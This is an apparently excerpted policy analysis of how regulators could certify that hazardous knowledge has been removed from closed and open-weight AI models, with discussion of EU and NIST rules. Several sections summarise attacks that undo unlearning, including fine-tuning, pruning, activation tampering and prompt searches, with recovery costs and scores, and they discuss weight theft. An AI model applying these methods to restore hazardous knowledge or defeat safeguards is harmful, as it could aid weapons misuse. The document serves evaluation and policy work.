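$$C(\theta)\le\min(C_{\text{scratch}},\,C_{\text{other}}) .$$

For the protein model, $C_{\text{scratch}}$ is at most about $19,000, excluding staff, data and failed runs. If a regulator required a floor of $1 million, which is the computing budget OpenAI assumed for attackers on gpt-oss, no protein model of this size could meet it. Even a model that resisted all further training would fail, because the attacker could train another from scratch.

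$C_{\text{other}}$ is lower still. Meta's original ESM-2 models, which had no such filter, are free to download. On a set of 217 mutation tests, they did slightly better at every size than the unfiltered models Maiwald and colleagues trained. Someone who wanted predictions about viral proteins would have no reason to spend $79 restoring the filtered model.

The practical value of a certificate for the filtered model would therefore depend on how many comparable models already contain the knowledge, and that number can change after the auditor signs it.

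### Parity with a reference model

Parity avoids the need to choose a dollar figure. The auditor runs the same attacks on the model and on a reference model, then compares the results. Write $W_\theta(A,B)$ for the model's highest score under attacks in $A$ within budget $B$, and $W_{\text{ref}}(A,B)$ for the reference model's. The model passes if

$$\max_{0\le B\le B_{\max}}\big[W_\theta(A,B)-W_{\text{ref}}(A,B)\big]\le\delta ,$$

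where $\delta$ is a small allowance for noise. The maximum over budgets is essential, because two very different models can score the same at either end. Before any attack, an unlearned model may look as ignorant as the reference model because its knowledge is suppressed. After enough training, both have learned the subject. The invented scores below show the pattern on a four-option test.

| Training tokens on the subject | Unlearned model | Reference model | Gap |
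|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| 1 million | 48% | 28% | 20 points |
| 10 million | 58% | 36% | 22 points |
| 100 million | 63% | 56% | 7 points |
| 1 billion | 65% | 65% | 0 points |

With an allowance of 5 points, an auditor would pass this model if they tested it only before the attack or only after a billion tokens. The full curves show that it fails badly. They also show that the leftover knowledge saves an attacker work, because the unlearned model reaches 48% after a million tokens, whereas the reference model needs between 10 million and 100 million.

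Real differences between models can also be large. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, an RMU model revealed little of the forgotten text before an attack, but far more than a reference model after both received the same training. Roland and colleagues found that GRAM did about as well as filtering, but they reported that comparison for a single attack budget, so it covers only one point on the curve.

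Maiwald and colleagues compared whole curves for a different purpose: to test whether a filtered model retrained on viral sequences had really caught up with an unfiltered one, or had only learned to do well on the recovery test. They further trained the retrained model, an unfiltered model and a still-filtered model on laboratory measurements of mutations. The retrained model kept pace with the unfiltered one at every step and ended within 0.001 of it on viral proteins, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. The still-filtered model ended 0.063 behind.

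The practical obstacle to parity is that someone has to train the reference model. This would cost another $19,000 for the largest protein model. The same rule and prices give about $75,000 for a text model like O'Brien and colleagues', which has 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. For a leading commercial model, it could mean repeating the developer's most expensive training run.

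Cheaper substitutes exist, but each covers less. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered and unfiltered models, so anyone can apply an unlearning method to the unfiltered one and compare the result with the filtered one. However, the models are small, so the result may not predict how the method works on the developer's own model. Deeb and Roger's test on held-out facts needs no reference model, but it can't measure skills.

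Parity also doesn't measure how much protection the removal gives. A perfectly filtered model passes by definition, since it never trained on the removed material. The filtered protein model would pass even though an attacker can restore it for less than $80. Parity is a good test of whether a developer has removed the knowledge, but a regulator who wants to know how long the removal would hold also needs the recovery cost.

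### Marginal risk

Marginal risk compares the world after a release with the world before it. Princeton CITP (2024), a university centre for technology policy, defines it as the added risk of releasing a model beyond that from existing technology and models already released. If $S$ is everything people can already use and $R(S)$ is the resulting risk of harm, a release passes when

$$R(S\cup\{\theta\})-R(S)\le\varepsilon .$$

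Nobody can measure $R$ directly, so an auditor would have to compare the highest score an attacker can reach using the new model with the highest score they can reach using anything already available. The existing models have to face the same attacks, or the new one will look worse than it should. Wallace and colleagues used a version of this test for gpt-oss, and OpenAI counted the results in favour of release.

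The test is appealing because it measures whether withholding a model would protect anyone. But a developer could also pass it without removing anything. Because ESM-2 is already public, Maiwald and colleagues could have released even their unfiltered protein models without adding much risk, though they chose to release neither the filtered nor the unfiltered weights. A low marginal risk may be a good reason to allow a release, but it is not evidence of removal, and a removal certificate should not present it as such.

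Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider marginal risk generally sensible and usually easier to measure than total risk, but they object to using competitors' models as the baseline. They point out that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety rules because a competitor had caused more deaths. In October 2025, at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred to comparisons with competitors' models.

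The main danger is that each release can justify the next. Suppose the limit is 3 points on a test of hazardous knowledge. Ten releases in a row could each add 3 points to the best score available, for a total of 30, without any developer breaking the rule. In general, after $n$ releases the risk can have risen by

$$R(S_n)-R(S_0)=n\varepsilon .$$

A fixed baseline prevents this drift. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* contrasts a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, with one that includes the riskiest models already available. Its review of company policies found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. If every model has to stay within 3 points of the 2023 baseline, the first nine releases don't raise the limit for the tenth. As long as attackers use only the best model available, the total increase also stays within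 3 points.

But with a fixed baseline, once any developer has released a model above the limit, the rule blocks every later model of similar ability, even if blocking them protects nobody. Princeton CITP recommends updating assessments regularly as more capable models come out, which would move the baseline and bring back the drift. A regulator would do best to ask for both figures, because the moving baseline shows what a single release changes and the fixed one shows how far the total has risen.

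Several developers can also cause the problem at the same time. Suppose that three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a disaster (an example adapted from the discussion of *Marginal risk is BS*, a forum post that attacks the concept). The chance of at least one disaster is $1-0.2^3$, or 99.2%. If any one of them were removed, it would still be $1-0.2^2$, or 96%. Each can therefore say that its model adds only 3.2 points, although the three together make disaster almost certain.

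Even a model that is no more capable than an existing one can add risk. According to Williams and colleagues, misuse risk stays the same only if attackers know about the existing model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using the two together. These conditions can easily fail for open-weight models. A new model with the same knowledge of biology might be better known, or small enough to run on a laptop.

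To prevent a race to the bottom, OpenAI's policy allows it to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model with weaker ones, but only to a level still more protective than the competitor's. A similar rule for open weights could require a new model to have a higher recovery cost than the existing model under the same attack. This would be a low bar if the existing model's developer had removed no knowledge, because that model's recovery cost would be close to zero.

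The filtered protein model shows how far apart the standards can be:

| Standard | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cost floor | Mutation predictions recover for $16 to $23 | Fails any floor above $23 |
| Parity | It never trained on viral proteins | Passes by definition |
| Marginal risk | ESM-2 is free to download | Passes, as would the unfiltered version |

### Would a strict top level ban open models?

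If the top level had no budget limit, no open-weight model could get a certificate. Developers could still release their models if certification were voluntary, but if the law required a certificate before release, it would ban all open-weight models, even one whose developer had removed every relevant document from the training data.

US policymakers have faced a version of this question before. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report favoured marginal risk as a way to avoid restricting open models more tightly than alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits. NTIA advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict the open models then available.

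That September the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), another Commerce Department agency, was consulting on draft guidance about misuse of powerful models. The draft advised developers not to widen access to a model until they had adequately managed the risk of misuse. SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, replied that this would be extremely difficult for any developer and perhaps impossible for developers of open models. The draft let developers set their own tolerance for risk, but SIIA predicted that people would expect them to eliminate the possibility of harm.

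The AI Alliance, a group of companies, universities and non-profits that supports open AI development, objected to recommendations that developers be able to monitor a model's use and withdraw access to it, calling them "inconsistent with the very nature of open foundation models". The AI Alliance and Princeton CITP both asked NIST to use marginal risk instead. For cases where that risk is low, Princeton CITP suggested alternatives to withholding a model, such as helping social media platforms and software developers defend against attacks.

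None of these groups was responding to a test of knowledge removal, but their objection would be stronger against a test that no open model can pass. SIIA also urged NTIA to assess risk along a gradient of access, from closed models through APIs and fine-tuning to downloadable weights. The industry may therefore accept grading if the top grade is achievable.

The dispute returned in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivalled leading American ones. Reports suggested that US officials were considering a ban on Chinese open models. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter, argued that software that anyone can study and improve has served the US well. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, the signatories asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions", and none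 of the original group sold access to a closed frontier model. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories by August 2, including OpenAI.

The letter's signatories base their case partly on safety, pointing out that closed models can also be breached or misused. On the economic side, *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026) quotes Harry Godfrey, who leads an association of nearly 200 startups, as calling a ban "an existential threat to hundreds of companies". These arguments concerned a ban on using certain models, but companies would lose much the same benefits if a certification rule stopped developers from releasing them.

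The case for a strict top level is that publishing a model's weights can't be undone. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control once they publish the weights. An auditor's mistake about an open model is therefore permanent, and attacks on the model will get easier for as long as copies survive. On this view, a developer whose model could seriously help someone build a weapon should have to show that the knowledge won't come back before publishing it, even if that means no such model can be published.

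Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts part of this argument but rejects a ban. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He also warns that open models are hard to monitor or fit with guardrails, and wants mandatory safety testing before release for both open and closed models. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, responds in the headline that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good", and notes that Anthropic has never released an open-weight model.

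Masnick's complaint would be fair if "dangerous capabilities" included anything a model could learn with unlimited training. Open weights are useful largely because users can retrain the model, but retraining also lets an attacker restore the removed knowledge. The complaint is weaker against a test with a stated training budget, because a model can pass it while users remain free to change the model. Even the AI Alliance accepts that developers should test open models for misuse before release. It is harder to agree on which results should stop a release.

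Irreversibility is a good reason for a higher floor at the top level and a wide safety margin for future attacks. It doesn't justify an unlimited test, because a regulator would learn nothing from a result that is the same for every model. A government that wants to keep the most capable models closed should say so in law, where people can challenge the decision. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any US licensing regime for weights should include free-speech protections, even though it is unclear whether weights count as speech.

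A finite floor can also become an unintended ban. For the 3-billion-parameter protein model, any floor above about $19,000 would be impossible to meet, and the free availability of ESM-2 makes even a much lower floor largely meaningless. Before setting a floor, a regulator should therefore estimate the cost of training a comparable model from scratch or adapting an existing one.

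## Is the lowest level enough for a closed model?

Under the graded proposal, a model behind a closed API only has to resist prompting, with no minimum set on the effort needed to recover the removed knowledge. One objection is that closed models do not always stay closed. Another is that an auditor who only sends prompts will miss attacks that nobody has invented yet.

### How closed models become open

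Developers sometimes publish a closed model's weights later. Elon Musk's company xAI did this in August 2025 with Grok 2.5, which Musk called its "best model last year", according to Jiang in *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*. Musk promised to do the same with Grok 3 within six months. A prompting certificate issued while Grok 2.5 was closed would have covered little of what people could do after downloading it. But planned releases are easy to deal with, because the developer chooses the date and can have the model tested at the open-weight level first.

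Model weights can leak without warning. In early 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online. In January 2024 Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of the company's models.

A brief search found no confirmed theft of a leading developer's own weights, but hackers have reached other companies' models. In November 2026 Fireworks AI, a startup that runs models for more than 10,000 customers, gave new details of an early October break-in. The breach had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, writes that the intruders accessed incomplete model weights. Fireworks had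 noticed the misuse of its credentials on October 6, but it first reported no sign of unauthorised access to customers' models. A certificate for one of those models could have stayed in force for about five weeks after the break-in.

A prompting certificate covers attackers who can only send prompts, whether or not they have permission, so it still holds after some breaches. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview, then in limited release. That gave the group use of the model, which is different from having its weights.

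### How well developers protect their weights

The usual security scale comes from a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the think tank RAND. It defines five levels by the attackers a developer could stop. Level 1 stops amateurs, Level 3 stops cybercrime groups and insiders, and Level 5 could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states. The report also identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

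Outsiders have little evidence about which level each developer has reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most leading developers were finishing Level 2 and moving towards Level 3, with perhaps a few starting on Level 4, but she added that no public source states this. RAND, in a later report on protecting research ideas, also thinks most leading developers may already take the measures the lower levels require. It notes that companies can protect weights more easily than ideas, because they can keep weights on secured servers. However, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that attackers could compress weights to make them much easier to smuggle out over a network.

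Developers' commitments leave gaps. AI Lab Watch, a site that scrutinises AI companies' safety plans, points out that Google DeepMind's framework only recommends security levels (2 to 4, depending on the model's capabilities) and has no accountability mechanism. Anthropic said it had put in place a standard meant to protect its weights against most attackers, but not all. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a first version of a standard for Level 5, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, only in May 2026.

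### A certificate that depends on security

Defenders of the lowest level can reply that security is a separate safeguard and should have its own audit. Developers already divide the work this way. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, quotes Anthropic's policy, which lists deployment and security measures separately. The EU's code of practice and NIST's draft guidance also address unauthorised access separately. Checking networks, staff and buildings takes different skills from attacking a model. If the removal test had to cover theft as well, auditors would have to test every closed model as though it were open, and grading by access would be pointless.

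The reply works only if the removal certificate depends on the security audit. The certificate might read: "This certificate is valid only while users can reach the model through the named API and no other way, and an audit within the past year has confirmed that its weights are secured to Level 3." It would lapse if the weights were stolen, leaked or published. The Fireworks case suggests that a provider should also have to report a suspected theft at once, before it finishes investigating.

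The condition keeps the certificate accurate, but it can't retrieve stolen weights. A regulator therefore also needs to know how much of the total risk comes from theft. Let $q$ be the chance that the weights get out during the year the certificate covers. Let $R_p$ be the chance of a serious incident if users can only prompt the model, and $R_t$ the chance of one if the weights get out. The overall chance is

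$$(1-q)R_p+qR_t ,$$

and theft accounts for more than half of it when

$$q>\frac{R_p}{R_p+R_t} .$$

Suppose $R_p$ is 0.1% and $R_t$ is 10% (both invented). Theft then contributes more risk than prompting once $q$ exceeds about 1%. At $q=2\%$, prompting contributes 0.098% and theft 0.2%, so perfect resistance to prompting would remove only about a third of the risk.

The developer could reduce the theft risk through better security instead of making the closed model pass an open-weight test. In the example, halving $q$ through better security would cut the theft term from 0.2% to 0.1%, the same reduction as from removal durable enough to halve $R_t$. Better security would also protect against misuse of the rest of the model's knowledge. Durable removal helps most when a thief posts the weights online and less skilled people download them. It helps much less against a thief who can defeat Level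 3 security, because that thief could probably afford to retrain the model.

The main weakness of this calculation is that nobody knows $q$. RAND's levels describe which attackers a developer could stop, but a regulator would still have to judge how likely stronger attackers are to try. If the model could cause a catastrophe in the wrong hands, $R_t$ may be so large that requiring only Level 3 is not enough.

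### Che and colleagues' experiment

Even if the weights stay private, prompt tests can miss the worst case. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) propose testing models with attacks that users can't carry out, much as engineers design buildings to withstand several times the load they expect.

They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and saved eight versions from each training run. The methods were RMU, RMU with adversarial training, ELM, gradient difference, RepNoise, TAR, circuit breaking, and PB&J, which alters the model's activations to disrupt the unwanted knowledge. They also included a model published by TAR's developers, for a total of 65.

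The team attacked each model in 11 ways. Five used only text:

- two searches guided by gradients
- a search for added text that the model would find likely
- added text that another AI model wrote and revised
- a handwritten heading that presented the questions as part of an expert-checked answer key

The other six attacks changed the model itself. One altered the numbers that represent the input words, one altered the activations in a middle layer, and one pruned 15% of the weights. The remaining three fine-tuned the model, one on Wikipedia text and two on biology papers in different ways. Each attack had to use the same text or change for every question, which made it hard to give the model the answers to individual questions.

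The table shows WMDP biology scores for the version of each method that best combined forgetting with general usefulness.

| Method | Before attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% |
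| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |

TAR looks like the exception, but it badly damaged the model, whose score on a test of written conversation fell from 0.78 to 0.12 out of 1. Gradient difference did similar damage and still failed under tampering.

Che and colleagues report that fine-tuning undid the unlearning within 16 training steps, although four of the nine runs in their list of settings took 25 to 50. Even a single step on 64 passages from harmless biology papers raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Those passages contained at most about 33,000 tokens, far too few to teach a model the subject, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

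### Whether tampering predicts prompting

The answer to the objection about future attacks depends on how tampering results compare with prompting results. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of the two kinds of fine-tuning on biology papers recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private prompt attack that most of the team had never seen, which approximates a future attack about as closely as an experiment can. Fine-tuning matched or beat this attack on 60 of the 65 models.

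Fine-tuning therefore usually gives a cautious estimate of what prompts can do, but this isn't guaranteed. Prompts sometimes did better than fine-tuning because Che and colleagues could compare only the attacks they ran, not the best possible ones. The 65 models are also less varied than one might expect from their number, since all came from the same Llama model and most were snapshots from eight training runs.

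An attack can set a good upper limit without showing which models are most vulnerable to prompts. Gentler tampering was better at showing this. Pruning, fine-tuning on Wikipedia text and altering the model's internal numbers tended to recover more from models that were weaker against prompts. The correlations were weaker with the institute's attack, and only pruning and fine-tuning on Wikipedia text still gave a clear signal. When the team used a few attacks to predict how badly a model would do under the worst prompt attack, including tampering raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. This modest gain may understate the benefit, because the prompt attacks resembled one another more than a truly new attack would resemble them.

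Tampering results on WMDP did little to predict how models would do on the institute's own questions about hazardous biology, once the team had allowed for the general correlation between the two tests. An auditor would therefore have to measure the effect of tampering attacks using the test that the certificate names.

Che and colleagues ran a parallel experiment on nine Llama 3 models, most of which their developers had trained to refuse harmful requests. Fine-tuning again tended to work better than prompting, but nine models were too few to show whether the results of one reliably predicted the results of the other.

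### The case for fine-tuning closed models in the test

The argument from these results is that an auditor should fine-tune a closed model even if its users never can. Let $P^*$ be the highest score that any prompt within the query budget could reach. If the pattern in the experiment holds for prompts that nobody has found yet, then

$$\text{best prompt found}\;\le\;P^*\;\le\;\text{score after fine-tuning}.$$

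If a model still scores below the pass mark after fine-tuning, the auditor has good evidence that it will also score below the mark when prompted, without having to search through what would be too many prompts to test.

If fine-tuning restores the knowledge, the range can be too wide to show whether a method passes. The table puts circuit breaking somewhere between 28% and 66%. At a pass mark of 35%, six of the eight methods would pass on the prompt results, but none would pass on the tampering results. Failing those six would penalize them for a weakness no customer can exploit, which grading by access was meant to prevent.

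The comparison with buildings also fails here, because fine-tuning is a different kind of stress from prompting. Extra load on a beam is more of the same stress, so if the beam fails at twice the expected load, an engineer knows how much margin it had. In Che and colleagues' statistical analysis, the main difference among the attacks was between fine-tuning on biology papers and everything else, and they accept that tampering and prompting may work through different mechanisms. A model that fails after one training step might also fail under a single clever prompt, or it might resist every prompt.

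Still, a provider can't assume that prompts won't reveal knowledge just because only fine-tuning has revealed it so far. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* used a gradient search to find a string of ordinary text that revealed the knowledge after prompt-only attacks had failed.

Making models pass the fine-tuning test could damage them, as happened with the TAR model. Newer methods such as MCU may avoid this damage, but until independent tests confirm that, a strict rule could lead providers to release worse products for little gain in safety.

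The effort of testing is a weaker objection. Che and colleagues' gradient-guided prompt searches ran text through the model between 2,560 and 25,600 times, compared with 1 to 16 times by their count for fine-tuning. Trying many settings, as a thorough auditor would, adds work, but auditors can use the attacks and scoring in Hossain and colleagues' shared toolkit rather than build their own. Access is a harder problem because giving an auditor the weights creates another copy that someone could steal, which raises $q$. The provider could avoid this by running the auditor's attacks on its own servers while the auditor watches.

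### What to test and what to certify

The dispute is easier to settle if we separate the certified claim from the test used to check it. A certificate for a closed API should cover only the prompt attacks in $A_{\text{prompt}}$, but the auditor can use any helpful method in $A_{\text{open}}$ to check it, including methods no user could copy.

A tampering result then counts as evidence, and need not decide the outcome alone:

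| Fine-tuning restores the knowledge? | A prompt restores it? | Result for a closed API |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Pass, with strong support |
| Yes | No | Search further for prompts, then pass with a warning or withhold the certificate |
| Either | Yes | Fail |

The regulator has to decide how to handle the middle row, because a longer search may not settle the question. For knowledge that could help someone cause mass casualties, withholding the certificate is reasonable even if it means failing some models that are safe in use. For less dangerous knowledge, the auditor could issue the certificate with a larger search, an earlier expiry date and a plain warning that the knowledge is still in the weights. The security auditor would also learn from the warning that a thief could restore the knowledge almost immediately.

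Passing a tougher test should not widen the certificate's claim. If a closed model resists all nine of Che and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, the longest of which took 50 steps, the result supports a claim about prompts. It does not justify selling fine-tuning access, because a customer could train for thousands of steps.

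## How do existing rules tie safeguards to access?

Official texts in the EU and the US already call for developers to take a model's planned release method into account when choosing and testing its safeguards. None of the texts discussed here certifies that a model lacks specified knowledge or sets a pass mark or an attack budget for each deployment mode.

### Which texts apply, and to whom

The most detailed text is the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, which sets out steps that developers can take to meet their safety duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission released the Code in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it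 is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. The safety chapter applies only to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ calculations.

The Commission can now enforce the duties behind the Code. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since August 2, 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, sent its first formal requests for information on August 24.

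The main US text, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), has less weight. It is the second draft of voluntary guidance, and a brief search found no final version. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* invited comments until March 15, 2025. By then, President Trump had revoked the executive order behind the draft. In March 2026, Werner added a note to *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) saying that the project was still active as of August 2025.

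### Testing against the access users will have

Measure 5.1 of the Code comes closest to tying safeguards to the three levels of access. It requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust" against attacks such as fine-tuning and jailbreaking (prompting a model in ways that get around its safeguards), "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". The measure doesn't match attacks to types of release, but a natural reading is that a closed API mainly has to withstand jailbreaking, while open weights also have to withstand fine-tuning. The measure also lets developers decide how much attack effort the safeguards must withstand.

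The Code (Samwald and colleagues) also requires testers to at least match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, and to test it with the tools that users will have. Those people can retrain an open-weight model, so testers should too. The Code requires state-of-the-art methods for drawing out what a model can do, and gives fine-tuning as an example without excluding closed models. It therefore allows testers to go beyond prompts and try attacks on a closed model that its customers couldn't carry out.

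Evaluators may also need much more access than customers have. Where appropriate, the developer must let them see activations and gradients and use the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations. It also tells developers to consider the security risk of giving evaluators this access. Giving the same access to an auditor checking for removed knowledge would carry the same risk.

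NIST comes closer to a graded test. It advises testers to consider each level of access an attacker might have, from a limited API to the model's code and parameters, and find the lowest one at which an attack succeeds. In the notation used for the certificate, with $\ell$ for the level of access, that is

$$\ell^*=\min\{\ell: W(A_\ell,B)>\tau\} .$$

In Che and colleagues' experiment, the best prompt attack on the RMU model reached 34% and the best tampering attack reached 57%. If the pass mark were 35%, testers would report that the model first fails somewhere above API access. To find out whether it would fail on a fine-tuning service, testers would have to attack it using only the settings that the service offers.

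Testers can overestimate the level of access an attacker needs but not underestimate it, because someone else may later succeed with less. Their result is therefore better evidence of where a model is unsafe than of where it is safe. If testers have less time or expertise than an attacker would, NIST suggests compensating by giving them more access or an easier task. It also suggests testing the model without safeguards, with them, and as part of a finished product. An auditor would need the test without safeguards to certify the model and the test of the finished product to certify the service.

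Both texts also provide for a margin of safety. NIST describes it as a buffer between the estimated risk and the risk that may follow in practice, needed because attackers keep learning after a model's release. It recommends a larger buffer for harms that are more severe or less certain. The Code's margin also has to allow for tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities and for safeguards that stop working. Neither text specifies how large the margin should be. If an auditor set it at 5 points below the 35% pass mark, the RMU model's score of 34% would be too high even for a closed API.

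These tests measure misuse, so a developer with a closed model could do well on them by using filters and checking customers' identities while the hazardous knowledge stayed in the weights. NIST lists unlearning among its possible safeguards, alongside data filtering and training that makes a model's safeguards harder to remove. The Code's examples include data filtering but not unlearning, though developers may use methods that the Code doesn't list. Removal is optional in both texts, and a developer doesn't have to show that it has removed anything.

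### Testing again when access widens

A developer can start with narrow access and widen it later. The Code suggests first offering an API only to vetted users, without releasing the weights, and admitting more people as evidence comes in. NIST advises developers to consider using an API to learn about a model's effects before they publish the weights, because publication is hard to reverse. It also asks them to consider whether to sell fine-tuning, because customers could train the model on dangerous tasks or make it refuse less often. NIST's guidance therefore covers all three deployment modes, but it treats them as choices for the developer and doesn't set a separate standard for each.

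Staging helps only if the developer reassesses the model before each step. Under the Code, the developer gives the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the risks are acceptable and names the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. A developer could list selling fine-tuning access or publishing the weights as such a condition.

The developer must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, or if the model's "affordances" change enough to undermine the explanation. The Code doesn't define affordances, but the term roughly means what a model's setting allows it and its users to do. An appendix lists affordances with other sources of risk, including access to tools and the way a developer releases the model. Moving from a closed API to fine-tuning or open weights should therefore normally require an update and a full new risk assessment.

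The deadline for the new assessment is less clear. If a developer deliberately changes a model, it must finish the assessment before making the change available. But publishing the weights of an existing model arguably changes only who can access it. A new assessment needed for any other reason is due within a "reasonable amount of time", which could mean after the release. Measure 4.2 closes most of this gap by allowing a developer to make a model available only if the risks are acceptable, and by requiring it to act in advance if it can foresee that they will soon become unacceptable.

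A developer might also try to reuse the closed model's assessment for an open version. The Code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe" to one the developer has already assessed. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from negligible differences, and there must be no known difference in affordances or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. The same weights would get the same test scores before and after publication, but anyone could fine-tune them afterwards. The developer could hardly call the open version similarly safe if fine-tuning restored hazardous knowledge.

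If the risks become unacceptable after release, the Code's remedies include restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model. Since downloaded copies can't be recalled, a developer of open weights could mostly just monitor public forums and software repositories, report serious incidents and update its report.

### Security while a model stays closed

A separate commitment in the Code requires developers to protect a model from theft until they publish its weights or securely delete them. Ending the duty at publication makes sense because anyone can then get the weights without stealing them.

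Before then, the developer must choose which attackers its security should stop, including at least insiders and outside groups without state backing. For the outside groups, the Code describes a team equivalent to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million. The team has substantial hacking infrastructure but no initial access to the company. This corresponds roughly to Level 3 on RAND's scale. The developer must also consider other attackers it expects, but the Code doesn't require every closed model to withstand a leading state.

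If a serious security breach involves the theft of weights, the developer must normally tell the AI Office within five days of learning or reasonably suspecting that its model was involved. A regulator could use such a report to suspend a closed-model certificate before the investigation finishes.

A model is exempt from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one downloadable model, presumably because a thief could download something better for free. Like the marginal-risk standard, the exemption tends to loosen over time, because each stronger open model exempts more closed models. It also doesn't specify which capabilities count. A closed model could be worse than an open one at programming and mathematics but contain more knowledge about viruses. If a certificate used this exemption, the comparison would have to cover the removed knowledge. The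 exemption applies only to security, so an exempt closed model still needs safeguards against jailbreaking.

NIST gives the more direct answer to the objection that closed models can leak. It advises developers to wait until they have sufficiently reduced the risk of unauthorised access before building a model that "relies on confidentiality" to limit misuse. If that risk rises, they should change or halt development until they have it under control. A model whose removed knowledge returns after a few steps of fine-tuning relies on confidentiality, so the advice supports a lower removal standard for a closed API only if the weights are secure.

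The draft's appendix on chemical and biological misuse applies similar reasoning to data filtering. Filtering may reduce the risk, but someone who steals the weights could fine-tune the model on the excluded data, and a model may perform well on related tasks without having seen that data. The appendix also says that developers may not need the highest level of security unless they expect sophisticated, well-resourced attackers. It suggests giving different users different capabilities. Ordinary dual-use biology might require only a basic identity check and monitoring, while help with spreading a pathogen would be highly restricted. Two customers of the same closed API could therefore face different limits.

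### Who is responsible for a modified copy

The AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Once other people change the model, the EU needs a rule for deciding whether they become providers too. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer an indicative test. Someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version if

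$$C_{\text{modification}}>\tfrac{1}{3}\,C_{\text{original}} ,$$

where both terms are amounts of training compute. If they can't find out or estimate the original figure for a model with systemic risk, the limit becomes a third of $10^{25}$ calculations, or about $3.3\times10^{24}$.

Restoring removed knowledge can take far less compute than the one-third threshold. The longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues used about 0.06% as much text as the model's original training. Since the model stayed the same size, the attack also took about 0.06% of the original compute, roughly 600 times less than the threshold. Their research model was too small to meet the guidelines' usual definition of a general-purpose model, so the comparison only illustrates the scale. For a model trained with $10^{25}$ calculations, reaching the threshold would cost about $11 million at the chip price and efficiency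 that Maiwald and colleagues assumed.

Someone could therefore restore hazardous knowledge and publish the result while staying well below the threshold. The Commission still has some room to hold that person responsible, because the underlying test is whether the change significantly affected the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, and the one-third figure is only an indicator of that. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes the figure more like a fixed rule and emphasises that most fine-tuning will fall below it. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

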